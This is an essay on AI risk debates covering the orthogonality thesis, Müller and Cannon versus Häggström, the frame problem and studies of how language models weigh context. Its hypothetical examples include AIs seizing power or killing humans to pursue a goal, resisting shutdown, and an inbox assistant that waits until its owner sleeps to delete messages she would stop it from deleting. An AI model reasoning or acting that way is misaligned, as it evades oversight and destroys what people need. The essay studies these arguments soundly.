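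But Elliot's case also shows that a person can lose some mental abilities and keep others, since he kept his knowledge and his test scores after losing whatever had guided his choices. It suggests that people need to care about *something* to act sensibly. A machine devoted to paperclips would care about something, in the sense that it would prefer one outcome to others. Nothing in Elliot's case suggests that acting sensibly requires caring about other people.

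Fraudsters are evidence on whether social understanding brings good values with it. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran an enormous Ponzi scheme for many years. He understood what made investors trust him and used it to take their money. He had grown up in a human society, and his social judgement made him more dangerous. In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser reported that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The study was small, and judging a dilemma on paper is easier than acting well.

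Mitchell's defenders could reply that these people are not much like a paperclip maximiser. Madoff wanted status as well as money, and many people with psychopathy are impulsive and plan badly, which suggests that missing emotions impair self-control and planning. No known human combines outstanding general intelligence with a single narrow goal. Even so, the cases show that someone can understand other people well and still be willing to ruin them.

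Ordinary values also don't protect everyone. In an interview with The Hub (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out that humans have cut down rainforests to make money and driven species extinct as a by-product. The people responsible had common sense and values, but gave those species too little weight. A machine could likewise have a rich set of values and give humans little weight.

Even if intelligence and kindness always went together in humans, this would be weak evidence that they do in machines. All humans share an evolutionary history, a type of brain and a long childhood, so billions of humans don't count as billions of independent kinds of mind. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), an exchange hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker himself says that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as airplanes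 do.

### Machines that did not grow up

In June 2023 Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, debated Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on whether AI poses an existential threat. Mitchell told The Hub beforehand that people learn how the world works by acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn is never written down. She did not think language models could have the same kind of knowledge, because they only learn passively from text, and she said they had no desires. Bengio, interviewed for the same series, said that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. His point applies little to a chatbot that only answers questions, but more to an agent that works towards a goal for hours.

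Pinker had given an example of the missing knowledge a few months earlier in Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023). He asked ChatGPT whether Mabel was alive at noon, given that she was alive at 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. It answered that it had no information about noon. Pinker said this was because it had never come across a text stating that people live for continuous stretches of time and that the dead stay dead.

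Leading models no longer have trouble with questions like this, and AI systems now surpass most experts on hard problems in mathematics and coding. They do so without having had a body or a childhood, which is strong evidence that these abilities don't require a human upbringing. Their success also suggests that models can learn a good deal of common sense without anyone stating it explicitly. Mitchell's 2019 forecast that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" now looks much less plausible.

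Her claim about integration is harder to refute. She had always accepted that machines could excel in narrow domains, and mathematics and coding offer well-defined problems whose answers are often easy to check. Heylighen cites early indications, from a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, that AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research, even with plenty of computing power, though the agents may soon improve.

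Language models have not developed apart from human society either. They learned from billions of documents written by people with bodies, childhoods and neighbours. Their success shows that a system can acquire expert skills without living a human life, but not that it could do so without absorbing human common sense. A better test would be a system that became generally capable without learning from anything humans had produced. The closest examples are programs that master chess or Go by playing against themselves, but their abilities are narrow.

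Someone could defend Mitchell by saying that any system that ignores context is not yet generally intelligent. No experiment could then prove her wrong, but her claim would be much less reassuring, because a system could fall short of general intelligence in this sense and still be able to run a laboratory or break into a bank's computers.

### One goal or many

Pinker does not rely on intelligence to supply good values. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" to reject the fear that a superintelligent machine would want to dominate people. He argues that humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because natural selection is competitive, and that an engineered system need not combine them. In a debate with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020),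 he calls the orthogonality thesis a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. So he agrees with Bostrom that intelligence and goals are separable, which Mitchell denies.

He objects that the paperclip maximiser has only one goal. In a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he says that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a thing and put it in charge. Neither claim implies the other, because a society might build a stupid machine or refuse to build an intelligent one.

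In support of the first claim, Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so engineers could not forget to add that ability. Even cars are designed to meet more than one goal. Their designers want them to go fast, but also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter.

Russell replied in the Future of Life Institute debate that the number of goals makes no difference. Once a system can trade its goals off against each other, they amount to a single ranking of possible futures. In the simplest case, with *n* goals, it ranks each outcome *o* by

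$$U(o) = w_1u_1(o) + w_2u_2(o) + \dots + w_nu_n(o)$$

where each *u* measures success at one goal and each *w* is the weight that goal receives. Anything that nobody thought to include has no weight at all. Russell's example is the colour of the sky. It appears on no list of human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He says that an objective with a thousand terms would probably still lack another million.

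Suppose a mail assistant's goals are to keep the inbox small, work quickly, and keep every message from the owner's contacts. It could balance all three perfectly and still delete a letter from the tax office, which is not one of those contacts. Pinker cannot say that greater intelligence would supply the missing goal, since he thinks goals come from outside intelligence. His first claim therefore shows only that an intelligent system would balance the goals it has. Russell complained that Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean behaving the way people want.

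Heylighen answers Russell better by denying that an intelligent creature's goals must form a single ranking. In living things, separate mechanisms respond to different situations and often conflict. A person who wants to lose weight eats without restraint when she is hungry and remembers her goal when she is less hungry. An extreme plan that serves one goal tends to conflict with another. A machine organised like this would not systematically sacrifice everything outside its goals, as a maximiser might. But it could still neglect anything its mechanisms didn't cover, and conflicting goals would not stop it from deleting the tax letter.

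Pinker also describes how reasoning can lead to concern for others. Someone who wants to persuade other people cannot insist that only his own interests count, because nothing is logically special about being "me". This gives a machine some reason to treat people impartially, or at least to appear to, but only if it needs their cooperation to achieve its goals.

Pinker and Mitchell also disagree about general intelligence. Mitchell argues about what it requires, whereas Pinker calls the concept meaningless because he thinks there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. Aaronson replied by imagining a simulation of Einstein that ran a thousand times faster than the original. He said that, given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Pinker objected that Einstein's genius did not extend beyond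 his field, and that faster thinking would not make experiments run any faster. He added that a thousandfold speed-up hardly helps in searching the vast space of possible theories. Aaronson answered that the simulation would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space.

The example is a good argument that superintelligence is a meaningful idea, but it does little to weaken Mitchell's position, because a copy of Einstein would presumably have his common sense and values too. Aaronson notes that his sped-up geniuses "still don't optimize arbitrary goals".

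### Whether anyone would build one

Pinker's second claim is that the disaster scenarios require engineers who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but would hand it control of the world without testing it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accidents and made technology safer. He also quotes Russell's own remark that nobody talks about "building bridges that don't fall down", because that is what building bridges means.

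The accident figures are good evidence that societies learn from failures they survive, but weaker evidence about a failure that leaves nobody able to correct it. Russell also doubts that tests would catch everything. Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. Testing a powerful AI is harder because developers would also have to check what it does to the world.

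Russell gave two examples of competent people empowering a system with a bad objective:

- LeCun had told him that anyone who put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deployed it worldwide would have to be extremely stupid. Russell asked about optimising for clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. The story shows that a sophisticated company can make this mistake, but also that it can notice and correct it.
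- Russell compared the fossil fuel industry to an algorithm that maximises profit regardless of other human concerns, an idea he credits to Danny Hillis. Its employees have common sense, but their personal wishes hardly affect what it does. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, which is that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation may be right, but it still describes a society that let a profitable activity continue while ignoring its side effects.

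Pinker's best reply is that if the world is too complex for testers to foresee everything an AI might do, it is also too complex for the AI to foresee everything people might do. The AI is therefore unlikely to defeat every attempt to control it. This is a good objection to stories about omniscient machines, but a system can do harm with much less foresight. Russell notes that the algorithms that choose what billions of people see on social media don't know that human beings exist.

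He nevertheless told Pinker he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings and thought people would respond by making AI safe or severely restricting it. Pinker regards such precautions as part of ordinary engineering, but Russell thinks engineers will take them only if people keep pointing out what could go wrong.

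## The view that the argument relies on two meanings of intelligence

Mitchell and Russell disagreed partly because they meant different things by "intelligent". Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for AI risk itself changes the meaning of the word halfway through. They reconstruct the case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
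2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (This is the orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. In the singularity claim they take it to mean general intelligence, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans "in virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching whatever goals one has. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid, just as it would be invalid to conclude that rivers hold savings because they have banks. Keeping to one meaning avoids the fallacy, but Müller and Cannon say that one of the premises then becomes doubtful:

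| Meaning of "intelligence" | Could a superintelligence threaten humanity? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | Yes |
| General | Yes | Doubtful |

Müller and Cannon agree that a generally intelligent machine would also have instrumental intelligence, but they say the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of its intelligence. The rest might include an ability to question the machine's goals.

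### Widening the frame

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is better than any human player but is not dangerous. Müller and Cannon argue that to become dangerous, such a program would have to widen its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant. Finding better moves would not be enough, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. In an example they take from Omohundro, a computer whose goal is to maximise its chess performance works out that it needs more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival. It might then study its opponents' psychology, or decide that the safest plan is to kill everyone.

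Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step back from a task as a feature of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a young child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes. They see no reason why a chess computer that can widen its frame to consider the electricity supply should not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

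In both of Müller and Cannon's examples, however, the person gives up an instrumental goal for something they already cared about more. The general may lose a battle on purpose to win the war. A chess computer that seizes the electricity supply is also still trying to win. Their conclusion requires the computer to do something more like questioning whether winning is worthwhile, and neither example shows that an ability to widen the frame leads to such questioning.

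### The superintelligent Go player

Müller and Cannon illustrate their complaint with an imaginary successor to AlphaGo that has superintelligent instrumental abilities. They list four thoughts that defenders of the warning expect it to have: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that killing all humans would too.

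Müller and Cannon then list ten thoughts that the machine supposedly lacks. These include the thoughts that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that some things matter more than Go, and that, everything else being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it and killing all humans has negative utility. They ask why a machine able to work out the first four thoughts would not reach the other ten. "The line seems to be arbitrary," they write.

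Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that calling a thought "accessible" to a machine could mean that the machine can consider whether the thought is true, or that it can also be led to accept the thought. A superintelligence can consider anything a human can. But greater intelligence makes an agent *less* likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because this is false. The Go player might reject some of the ten thoughts for the same reason.

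Take the claim about killing all humans. By the player's standard, utility is simply the number of games it wins. Suppose it has one game to play, with a 90% chance of winning if it leaves people alone and a 99% chance if it kills them all. Killing them raises its expected utility by

$$0.99 - 0.90 = 0.09$$

But the claim says "everything else being equal", which includes the chance of winning. With that chance held fixed, the deaths do not change the player's utility. They do not have negative utility in either case, so the player is right to reject the claim as it understands it. It can likewise deny that keeping a promise is better, because keeping a promise does not in itself win games.

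Müller and Cannon could object that they did not mean utility by the player's standard. One of them, posting on LessWrong as VCM (Müller's initials), explained that another item on the list used the word in Jeremy Bentham's sense, which concerns pleasure and pain. Häggström's answer is that the player could agree that killing everyone would reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering, or would violate the Ten Commandments, and do it anyway because it cares only about Go.

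Several of the other thoughts also present no difficulty. The player can accept that stabbing someone hurts them and deny only that it should therefore avoid stabbing people. It may agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, since inconsistent goals could make it lose games. VCM said that, on the authors' interpretation, the orthogonality thesis implies that a machine *cannot* consider such things. But Bostrom's definition concerns which goals a machine can have and doesn't limit what it can think about.

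### Whether it would revise its goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and reject them all because humans do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström considers each in turn:

- It might be unable to reflect on its goals. He rules this out, because a superintelligence can do any kind of thinking that humans can.
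- It might be able to reflect but not do so. He expects it to think about its instrumental goals all the time. How often it would think about its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design.
- It might reflect but never revise its final goal. This is close to what he expects, because of goal integrity. The exceptions he allows resemble the owner's threat to uninstall her mail assistant. For example, a more powerful AI might capture a paperclip maximiser and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems.
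- It might revise its goal but not act on the new one. He thinks this makes no sense, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve.

The human example does not refute this, because it shows only that a general intelligence *can* revise its goals. Müller and Cannon still need a reason to think that a superintelligence would do so and would end up with better ones. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), suggests that humans may not revise their final goals either, if these are basic drives such as those for food and oxygen. This is less convincing, since people on hunger strike can put a political cause above eating. Dung also says that intelligence and final goals may be independent in AI even if they are not in people.

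### What moral realism would change

Häggström's reply assumes that "better" means better by the player's own standard. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover that killing people is wrong, much as it might discover a new theorem.

Häggström points out that the existence of moral truths would not be enough to make the machine safe. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would also have to be able to discover those truths, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls these three conditions together the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three hold, much of his defence fails, and the Go player would probably give up its goal.

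Moral internalism is the idea that moral judgements motivate those who make them. It has a long history, and *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) mentions Socrates' claim that nobody knowingly does wrong. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

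Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that when she calls something wrong, she is not making a genuine moral judgement. They could say the same about a superintelligence that said killing was wrong and then killed everyone, but Dung writes that this is "not comforting."

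This makes Häggström's Tall Order harder to satisfy. If genuine moral judgements must motivate, intelligence has to guarantee that the machine makes genuine judgements, not just that it gives the right answers in an ethics exam. Dung sees no reason why it should, because internalists themselves do not attribute the professor's failure to a lack of intelligence.

Müller and Cannon allow that a machine with moral insight but no moral motivation might be possible. They say this is an extra assumption that needs defending, and that such a machine may have no motivation at all, in which case it might not be a threat. But a Go player that doesn't care about morality still has the goal of winning. Dung also denies that defenders of the warning need an extra assumption, since the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals, not from moral reasoning.

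Müller and Cannon also suggest that defenders could rescue their argument with relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. Extinction would then be a "risk" only in some people's ethics, and nobody could discuss whose ethics were better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He is highly sceptical of moral realism but says that he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. Defenders also don't have to reject realism. VCM asked on the forum whether a moral realist could accept the orthogonality thesis. A realist who denies that moral knowledge motivates action can accept it without contradiction.

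Even a machine that acted on the true morality might not protect people. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of a form of utilitarianism that would have the machine turn all the matter it can into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains would be a poor use of that matter. Bostrom suggests that humans, if they still had a choice, could keep the Milky Way and let the machine convert almost everything else. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate this view.

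### How general a dangerous AI must be

Häggström thinks the argument can use instrumental intelligence in both premises. He says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, so he sees general intelligence as instrumental intelligence across a very wide range of tasks. VCM replied to other critics that instrumental intelligence would be very limited, and that an AI would need a fairly high degree of generality to threaten humanity, which would "exclude orthogonality".

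This is a claim about two thresholds. Suppose generality could be measured on a single scale, and that an AI becomes able to threaten humanity at level $g_d$ and reliably corrects bad goals at level $g_c$. Müller and Cannon's argument requires

$$g_c \le g_d$$

If $g_d$ is lower, an AI between the two thresholds could be dangerous and still have a bad goal. Müller and Cannon do not show which threshold is lower.

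An AI may become dangerous before it has general intelligence. Häggström (2022), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument*, denies that an AI would need general intelligence to seize control of the world. Dung likewise thinks an AI could plausibly overpower humanity by being better than humans in a few strategically important areas. Müller and Cannon accept a weaker version of this point, concluding that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps amounting to a catastrophe, though they do not call this superintelligence.

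Another response is to change the definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that it could include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. Cannon, in *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the usual definitions cover solving a problem but not deciding what the problem is. He proposes making AI more like humans, for instance by giving it a body, so that similar things would be relevant to both. These are suggestions about what developers should build. As with Mitchell's account, a stricter definition would not make a machine that failed to meet it any safer.

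### Whether the final goal is fixed

The Go player can therefore consider all fourteen thoughts, and the important difference is between what it believes and what motivates it. This answers Müller and Cannon's question about the line, but it assumes that the player has a fixed final goal.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a brilliant paperclip maximiser could not come to see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips would never have been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, no change of mind could count as a change of final goal. Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity", because it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* similarly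 argues that the paperclip example relies on the unstated assumption that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection.

Häggström, like Bostrom, thinks people have changes of heart partly because they don't know their final goals. The closest human equivalent he finds to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for his next dose. But an AI could be just as unclear about its final goals as most people are about theirs.

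Dung gives some evidence that a highly capable AI could pursue a narrow goal while ignoring the context humans take for granted. Developers can train an AI to be excellent at maximising almost any reward, and some game-playing systems learn to move in circles forever because this collects points. But he assumes that the reward determines the system's final goal, whereas a trained system may acquire a different one. He also leaves open whether an AI could learn to handle a wide range of real-world tasks by training on an arbitrary reward.

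An AI's goals could change without improving. VCM said the authors assumed that the results of reflection would not be random, but admitted that they had no theory of how goals relate to each other, or of whether an agent needs some fixed goal to judge anything. Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could settle at almost any point. If the Tall Order holds, it can settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. There could also be a limited number of places to settle, some much better for people than others, and developers would then have to start the AI with a goal that leads to one of the good ones.

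## Whether a system can use context to choose means and leave it out of its ends

A machine would have to know a great deal about people, law and machinery to cover the Earth with paperclip factories, and it would have to recall the relevant parts when it needed them. Müller and Cannon asked why such a machine would think of everything that helped its plan and nothing that counted against it. The answer depends partly on how a reasoner finds what is relevant, known as the frame problem.

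### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes ran into the problem in 1969 while trying to describe everyday actions in logic. To prove that a person could look up a number and make a call, they had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the phone book. In a similar example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot paints a chair blue and then moves it into the garden. The robot can deduce that the chair is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, unless someone has added a rule that moving things does not change their colour. With *M* actions and *N* properties, a programmer needs almost *M* × *N* such rules, so a robot with 100 actions in a world of 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000, most of them obvious. McCarthy's note *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) defines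 the frame problem as how to avoid stating them all.

The natural remedy is a general rule that nothing changes unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this rule because the rule has exceptions that nobody has thought of yet (someone might move the chair into a pot of paint, which would change its color), and in classical logic new premises never cancel a conclusion. Researchers developed other logics that allow for exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical problem as more or less solved.

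Philosophers took up a wider problem, which Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates with three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. This is a case of *not applying* context, because R1 has every fact it needs, including the bomb's location, but does not infer that the bomb will come along.

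Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes as it is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. Being thorough does not help, because every action has endless consequences and very few of them matter.

The last robot, R2D1, labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, adding thousands of consequences to its list of things to ignore, when the bomb goes off. A reasoner saves no time if it has to examine a fact before ignoring it, so it needs to ignore most of what it knows without examining it.

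Better knowledge would not have saved these robots. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect, including a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. It would still have to find that number among countless others, such as the chance that there are no live elephants in the room. Even a perfectly accurate *P* in the expected utility formula would be useless to a machine that could not find the probability it needed.

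Each robot fails at its own goal of saving its battery, so the story is about choosing means rather than about faulty goals.

### Why anything might be relevant

Which facts are relevant depends on the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters more that it can now reach the surface under the cup. A programmer could list what is relevant in each situation, but the robot would still have to recognise which situation it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that it could do this only by picking out the relevant features, and that their relevance depends on a broader situation, which the robot would also have to recognise. Wheeler (2008) writes in *Cognition in Context* that Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption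 that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that nobody could decide in advance what is relevant, because anything a person knows could turn out to matter. A strike at a foreign port, for example, might be a reason to order printer paper today. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast retrieval does not solve it. A search engine can quickly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but something has to suggest that search first.

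Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the philosophers' objections only superficially related to the original problem. The objections may therefore deserve another name, but people somehow find relevant facts quickly, if imperfectly, and a machine able to outwit people would have to do the same.

### An obstacle or a reason to stop

A machine carrying out a vast plan could not often make R1's mistake. It would have to foresee which officials might refuse a permit, what would overload the power grid, and what would make the neighbours suspicious, and nobody could give it a complete list of such problems. By the time it was dangerous, it would have largely solved the problem of working out which facts matter to its plans, and it would know without being told that people do not want to become paperclips. The question is whether that knowledge would also limit its goal.

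One reason to doubt that a system could use context only to choose means is that a fact's relevance depends on the purpose of the task. An assistant told to clear an inbox has to decide whether archiving counts as clearing, and whether to empty the trash folder afterwards. It can't decide sensibly without some idea of why the owner wants the inbox cleared. If she wants it cleared so that she can find her mail, a tax letter has to stay. The assistant would learn this the same way it learned everything else about the task. It would seem to need an extra filter to keep the facts that help it and discard the ones that limit it, and it is hard to see where that filter would come from.

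In a puzzle of McCarthy's, which Dennett quotes, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A man given the puzzle suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. When he is told there is no bridge, he suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. He has plenty of ideas for crossing the river, but he has missed the purpose of the task, which is to solve a puzzle.

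But the same example can support the opposite view. For a family that really needs to get across, the bridge is an excellent suggestion. The man might understand the conventions of puzzles but only want to reach the other side. His knowledge of the conventions limits his answers only if he is trying to solve the puzzle.

Defenders of the warning can say the same about a machine. Dennett describes planning as imagining an action, seeing its likely outcome and then evaluating that outcome. The frame problem concerns how the planner can predict the outcome in time to act. Solving it would let a machine predict outcomes well, but would not determine how the machine evaluated them. If a machine's only goal is an empty inbox, the prediction that its owner will object is highly relevant, because she might switch it off. The machine plans around her objection and needs no extra filter to keep it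 out of its goal.

Suppose the owner of an inbox needs 300 of its 5,000 messages. Two assistants know which messages she needs and that she would object to losing them. They also know that if they start deleting at random now, she will stop them after 1,000 deletions, about 60 of which will be messages she needs. At night she will be asleep and unable to stop them. One assistant gains a point for each deletion. The other gains the same points but loses 20 points for each message it deletes that she needs.

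| Plan | Messages deleted | Needed messages lost | Score counting only deletions | Score counting her losses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at random now | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | −200 |
| Delete everything tonight | 5,000 | 300 | 5,000 | −1,000 |
| Delete only what she does not need | 4,700 | 0 | 4,700 | 4,700 |

The assistant that counts only deletions waits until she is asleep and deletes everything. If it had not known that she would object, it would have started at once and she would have stopped it, so its understanding of her leaves her worse off. The assistant that also counts her losses keeps the 300 messages. The two assistants make the same predictions and differ only in *U*.

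If the owner goes on holiday and can't stop anything, the assistant that counts only deletions no longer needs to wait until night, because her objection can't get in its way. The other assistant still keeps her messages, because its reason for keeping them doesn't depend on whether she can interfere.

Skill at finding relevant facts therefore doesn't by itself add the unstated limits to a machine's goal. If an assistant's goal is to do what its owner wants, the argument from purpose is right, and the assistant will respect more of her limits as it gets better at finding them. But the argument assumes that the machine shares her purpose in setting the task, and, as Bensinger argued, a machine can understand a purpose without sharing it. A machine that learned what is relevant from human examples might also pick up human purposes, depending on its design.

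### Relevance in language models

Language models often find relevant facts easily, without working through lists of axioms. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked models to act as a city guide directing someone to a library. The prompt listed ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building that might collapse, and mimosa in bloom. The models had to say which facts affected the route, then replan when a path closed and the visitor decided to go on to a museum. Oka ran 13 model set-ups five times each and scored the answers on six criteria. Several commercial models scored consistently well. This is weak evidence that they have solved the wider frame problem, since Oka used one prompt and devised the scoring criteria for the study. Oka also told the models to sort the facts by relevance and gave them only ten, whereas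 nobody told R1 to consider the bomb.

A question that spread on social media in February 2026 gives no such help. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer is ambiguous. A model might say "drive" because it noticed that the car has to be there, or because it treats driving as the safe choice. To tell the difference, they wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. If $p_A$ is how often a model chooses the action that the requirement calls for when the requirement applies, and $p_R$ is how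 often it chooses that action when the requirement does not apply, the model's selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always drives has a selectivity of 0, as does one that always walks. Ten models chose the required action in 80% to 100% of trials when the requirement applied, but also in 12% to 39% of trials when it did not. Their selectivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.88, compared with 0.87 for human raters, although the human figure is inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the test questions. The models did worst when an object had to be present, as in the car-wash question. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

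Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. Let $s(d)$ be how strongly a model prefers walking at distance *d*, with negative values meaning that it prefers driving. If the need for the car settled the question, $s(d)$ would be negative at every distance. Instead, the results roughly followed

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee shop}}(d) + \delta$$

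where $\delta$ is a fairly constant push towards driving. The models treated the need for the car as one consideration to add to the distance, when it should have overridden the distance altogether. Six of them recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving throughout, but it had only a slight preference for walking even when the destination was a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9). A push of −2.5 was enough to tip it towards driving.

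A model that tells someone to walk to the car wash makes the same kind of mistake as R1, because following its advice will not get the car washed. This is evidence of poor planning and does not support the idea that models understand people's wishes but disregard them. The opposite error also matters for safety tests. An assistant that refuses to delete anything will never delete the tax letter, but its refusal does not show that it has noticed why the letter matters.

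*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which models noticed a problem and went ahead anyway. The researchers gave 12 models 1,145 impossible requests, such as fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that invited calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These rates do not show how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail.

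Wu and colleagues report that one model, GLM-5.1, complied 86.2% of the time after recognising the problem, but their calculation leaves out the responses in which it recognised the problem and refused. With those included, the figure is about 56%, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also took the requests that four models had knowingly complied with and asked the models about the underlying facts without the task. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time.

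The models state the problem, but it does not change what they do. This is more likely to be because the request leads them to give the kind of answer the user seems to expect than because they are *not weighing* context. A model that calculates the cost of petrol for an electric car gains nothing by ignoring the battery. Wu and colleagues found that a short instruction to check whether a task was feasible substantially raised the success rate in both models they tried it on. All their requests contained a trap, though, so the instruction might just have made the models more suspicious. Li and colleagues tested for this with their paired questions, trying three kinds of prompt on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04.

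A small experiment supports the idea that thinking about a purpose brings relevant facts to mind. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the car-wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in several forms, 20 times each. The model never recommended driving when given only the question. Adding facts about the car, including where it was parked, raised the success rate to 30%. Requiring the model to state the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. Jo did not ask a matching question where walking was correct, so some of the improvement could be a general shift towards driving.

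### Losing track of a limit or never giving it weight

The benefit of such a framework can disappear in a longer prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the framework was its only instruction. When the framework was part of a much longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The experiment covers one model and one question, but it shows that a model can fail to use a helpful instruction in its prompt.

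An agent can also lose an instruction altogether during a long task. Summer Yue believed this happened to OpenClaw when its software compressed its earlier material. If each compression has a 2% chance of dropping a particular instruction, an agent has a 36% chance of still having that instruction after 50 compressions.

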